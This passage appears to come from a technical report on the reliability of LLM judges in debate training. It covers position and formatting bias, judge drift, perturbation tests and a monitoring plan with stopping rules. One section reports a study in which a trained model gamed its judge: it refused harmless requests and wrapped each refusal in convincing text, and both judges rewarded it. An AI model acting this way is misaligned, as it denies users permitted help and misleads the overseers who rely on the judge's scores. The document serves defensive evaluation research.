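This judge could solve 93% of the problems. If it had worked independently when told to recompute, it would have accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake itself, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted 72%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its calculation.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of committing first. The last two methods also base the verdict only on a match, not on the judge's opinion of the proposer's reasoning. The judge may also have had a higher token limit. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored answers could write only 256.

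### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The bound offers little protection on problems that the judge cannot solve. In Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the problems on its own, so it could accept up to 87% of wrong answers without exceeding the bound. It would probably accept far fewer, because two models rarely make exactly the same mistake. The bigger problem is that a strict matching rule would make it reject nearly every correct answer it could not have found itself, and debate is supposed to let a judge accept such answers.

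Zhou found a similar limit in programming, where correct programs can differ, so a judge cannot simply compare answers. Each judge outlined its own solution before scoring 16 programs per problem. Zhou measured how far the pass rate of the programs each judge scored highest exceeded their success on hidden tests. Outlining a solution first reduced this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

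Zhou did not test debate. A developer could try a looser version of Zhou's method in which the judge records a provisional answer, reads the debate, and may change its answer only after checking the step that prompted the change. Comparing the provisional and final answers would also show how often the debate changed the judge's answer and in which direction.

### Judges that reason before scoring

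A judge can also reason as it reads. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied whether this prevents judge hacking on requests with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay. They treated scores from the model gpt-oss-120b as the truth, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them, then used each small judge to train other models.

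| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect) | Reference judge's scores for the models trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

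Agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict which judges would resist hacking in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but was still hacked, while the 4B reasoning judge seemed to resist hacking. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the hacking.

The rising scores were misleading. A small Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests and surround each refusal with text that made it look correct. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of its outputs and found that it did this consistently. The reference judge kept rewarding the refusals even after they rewrote its instructions to target them. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, was also misled. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, it preferred the Llama model's outputs to the comparison model's about 90% of the time, which placed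 the Llama model above Gemini 2.5.

The reasoning judges had probably learned to copy the reference judge more closely, including its errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning prevents hacking, and it gives a reason not to treat a second model's approval as proof of quality. It also had no critic, which could have pointed out that the requested essay was missing.

More reasoning made the small judges harder to exploit. Models hacked judges that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than those that averaged 200, and the judges that resisted hacking longest used nearly 1,000. This takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to reason about every attempt the model makes. Liu and colleagues gave the judge as many processors as the rest of the training used. Having the judge compare answers in pairs, instead of scoring them one at a time, made training take about six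 times as long.

### How trained judges age

A judge that stays the same can become less accurate when the models it assesses change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by older, weaker models, then tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. A judge was scored as correct on a pair only if it picked the correct answer with the two answers shown in either order.

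The study combined three judge models with three training methods. On difficult maths problems, all nine combinations were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. This gain is stronger evidence than the initial drop because it comes from comparing two judges on the same test, whereas the drop may partly reflect harder pairs.

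Retraining had little effect on how well the judges assessed older answers, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points. A developer may not need to train a new judge from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old judge on newer answers, it scored within a point of a fully retrained judge for two of the three models.

Judges were less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a judge's accuracy.

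All the answers came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. A judge could become outdated faster in debate training, where every step changes the proposer to make its answers more convincing to that judge. A developer could keep retraining the judge during the run, but this requires a steady supply of new, reliably labelled answers.

### Swapping the order and asking again

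Position swapping tests whether a judge favours an answer because of where it appears. The judge compares two answers twice, in opposite orders, and its preference counts only if it picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of judgements needed. Swapping suits pairs of answers or speeches written simultaneously, but not a solution and its critique, because the critique makes little sense before the solution.

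Repeated sampling, or asking a judge the same question several times and combining the verdicts, corrects random variation but not a consistent preference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with itself when asked again | Position bias (percentage points) |
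|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 |

Both judges almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, but the order of the answers influenced that verdict. The least biased judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 0.2 points from an even split. Using eight votes per debate, as Kenton and colleagues did in training, therefore made the reward more precise but could not remove a bias that all eight votes shared.

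A judge's position bias also depends on the task and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in that study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which had judges compare summaries, the order affected Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose the second summary in both orders. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the source article. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them reversed the bias of three of the four judges. Developers should therefore measure bias with the exact prompt the judge will use.

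Allowing ties makes a judge more consistent but less decisive. Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and had them write notes on each criterion before comparing. Together, the changes reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, down from 37% to 73% when they wrote notes but couldn't declare ties. A tie provides no training signal about which answer is better.

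Even strong judges are inconsistent when two answers are close in quality, as they often are in training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare answers from a single model. The best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of these pairs. Inconsistency fell by 16% when judges wrote their own rubric for each question before judging, while more reasoning helped only slightly.

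A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how often judges agreed with people's preferences on 400 comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 percentage points. Combining swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not significantly improve Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. These judges had shown almost no position bias in a separate test, so some of the gain may have come from calling more pairs ties, which counted as correct when people had also called them ties.

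### Removing stylistic cues

Formatting influenced the same judges much more than position did. Soumik gave them pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. Three judges chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one by 68 to 76 percentage points, Llama 3.3 70B by 40 and GPT-4o by 10. On a sample of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time.

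A simple program can remove formatting cues by converting every answer to plain text before the judge reads it. In debate, it could also remove the bold type and capital letters that the critic used in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. However, it could damage tables and computer code, where layout carries meaning, and it would not remove false accusations or an authoritative tone. A model could rewrite every speech in a neutral style, but it might also correct an error or introduce one, and the judge would then assess a different argument.

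Results on length are less consistent. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but 57% after the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred padded answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges. However, they used ordinary pairs of answers, whereas Soumik padded one answer in each pair. Word limits on debaters can also reduce the advantage of length.

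### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes an answer in a known way and checks whether the verdict responds as it should. It is a way to find a judge's weaknesses before training begins. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a free tool from the research organisation RAND that generates such tests:

| Change to the answer | What the verdict should do |
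|---|---|
| Rewrite it so that it breaks the marking rules | Change |
| Alter only the spacing or indentation | Stay the same |
| Paraphrase it | Stay the same |
| Make it longer or shorter without changing the content | Stay the same |
| Submit it again unchanged | Stay the same |

None of the four judges that Dev and colleagues tested was reliable on all four sets of tasks. On two of the three sets with layout tests, changes to spacing and indentation caused more errors on average than any other change. In records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations, and the other three judges each caught 14. Most tests had only 10 to 16 items, so these results are more useful for finding possible weaknesses than for ranking judges.

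A judge's verdict has to change when a response changes in a way that matters, as well as stay the same when the change is irrelevant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 493 pairs of responses, one written to satisfy a rule and one written to break it. The verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of pairs, changed in the wrong direction for 17.8% and stayed the same for the rest. Verdicts decided by coin toss would change in the right direction for 25% of pairs, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance.

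A developer can also test a debate judge by changing the arguments while keeping the solution the same. Removing a decisive objection from the transcript should make the judge more likely to accept the wrong answer. If the developer adds a false objection to a correct answer, as in the audit described earlier, the verdict should stay the same.

### A monitoring plan

Perturbation tests cover only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test, and debaters may find others during training. The developer therefore needs to keep a set of problems with known answers hidden from the judge and out of the training process.

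First, the judge regularly reassesses a fixed set of old answers, which *Who Drifted* (2026) calls an anchor set. The answers and their human labels never change, so any shift in the verdicts beyond random variation must come from the judge, such as when a provider has updated the model. Second, at every checkpoint (a saved stage of training), the current proposer answers the hidden problems and the debates run as usual. If the judge makes more errors on these new answers but not on the anchor set, the debaters have probably learned to exploit the judge.

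Suppose the hidden set has 400 problems:

| Checkpoint | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 57% | 60% | 15% (24 of 160) | 15% (36 of 240) |
| Step 200 | 64% | 68% | 16% (20 of 128) | 14% (38 of 272) |
| Step 400 | 73% | 69% | 35% (43 of 124) | 10% (28 of 276) |

After step 200, accuracy barely improves and the false-positive rate more than doubles, but the steadily rising acceptance rate makes training appear to be going well. The 95% interval for the last false-positive rate runs from about 26% to 43%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. A much smaller hidden set could miss the change, especially as the proposer improves and gives fewer wrong answers to test the judge on.

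The hidden set cannot cover tasks without known answers, so the developer also needs to audit the judge's verdicts on real work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people relabel about 300 items a week. The sample includes items that the judge accepted, rejected or sent back for revision, and gives extra weight to new material. A decline in the judge's performance triggers retuning. A person must approve the new version, and the old one remains available. The judge never declined enough to trigger retuning during the system's large online trial, so the trial did not test whether the process can repair a failing judge.

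In debate training, a stronger judge could do most of this relabelling, but it should have something the regular judge lacks, such as source documents, a way to run programs or time to solve the problem before reading the debate. Greater size is not enough, since in Zhou's experiment a 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers from the model trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. People should review the cases where the two judges disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* similarly recommends fresh human judgements in every round of a public ranking, because systems can learn to satisfy the judge that ranks them.

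The developer should set the stopping rule before training starts, when there is no promising run to protect. For the example above, it could be:

1. Pause training if the false-positive rate exceeds 25% at any checkpoint, and test a second batch of hidden problems.
2. If the second batch confirms the problem, return the debaters to the last checkpoint that passed. Replacing only the judge would leave them with the habits they learned from the old one.
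3. Accept a new judge only if it passes the original audit and rejects most of the wrong answers that fooled its predecessor.
4. Pause as well if the false-negative rate exceeds 40%, since a judge that rejects almost everything gives the proposer little to learn from.
5. If verdicts on the anchor set shift, stop using the judge's scores until the cause is known.

The right limits depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The hidden set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps using it to choose checkpoints, prompts and judges will gradually select those that happen to do well on it. The developer should keep some of the problems unused until a final test. If no available judge stays within the limits, the developer should stop using a model judge to train on that task.
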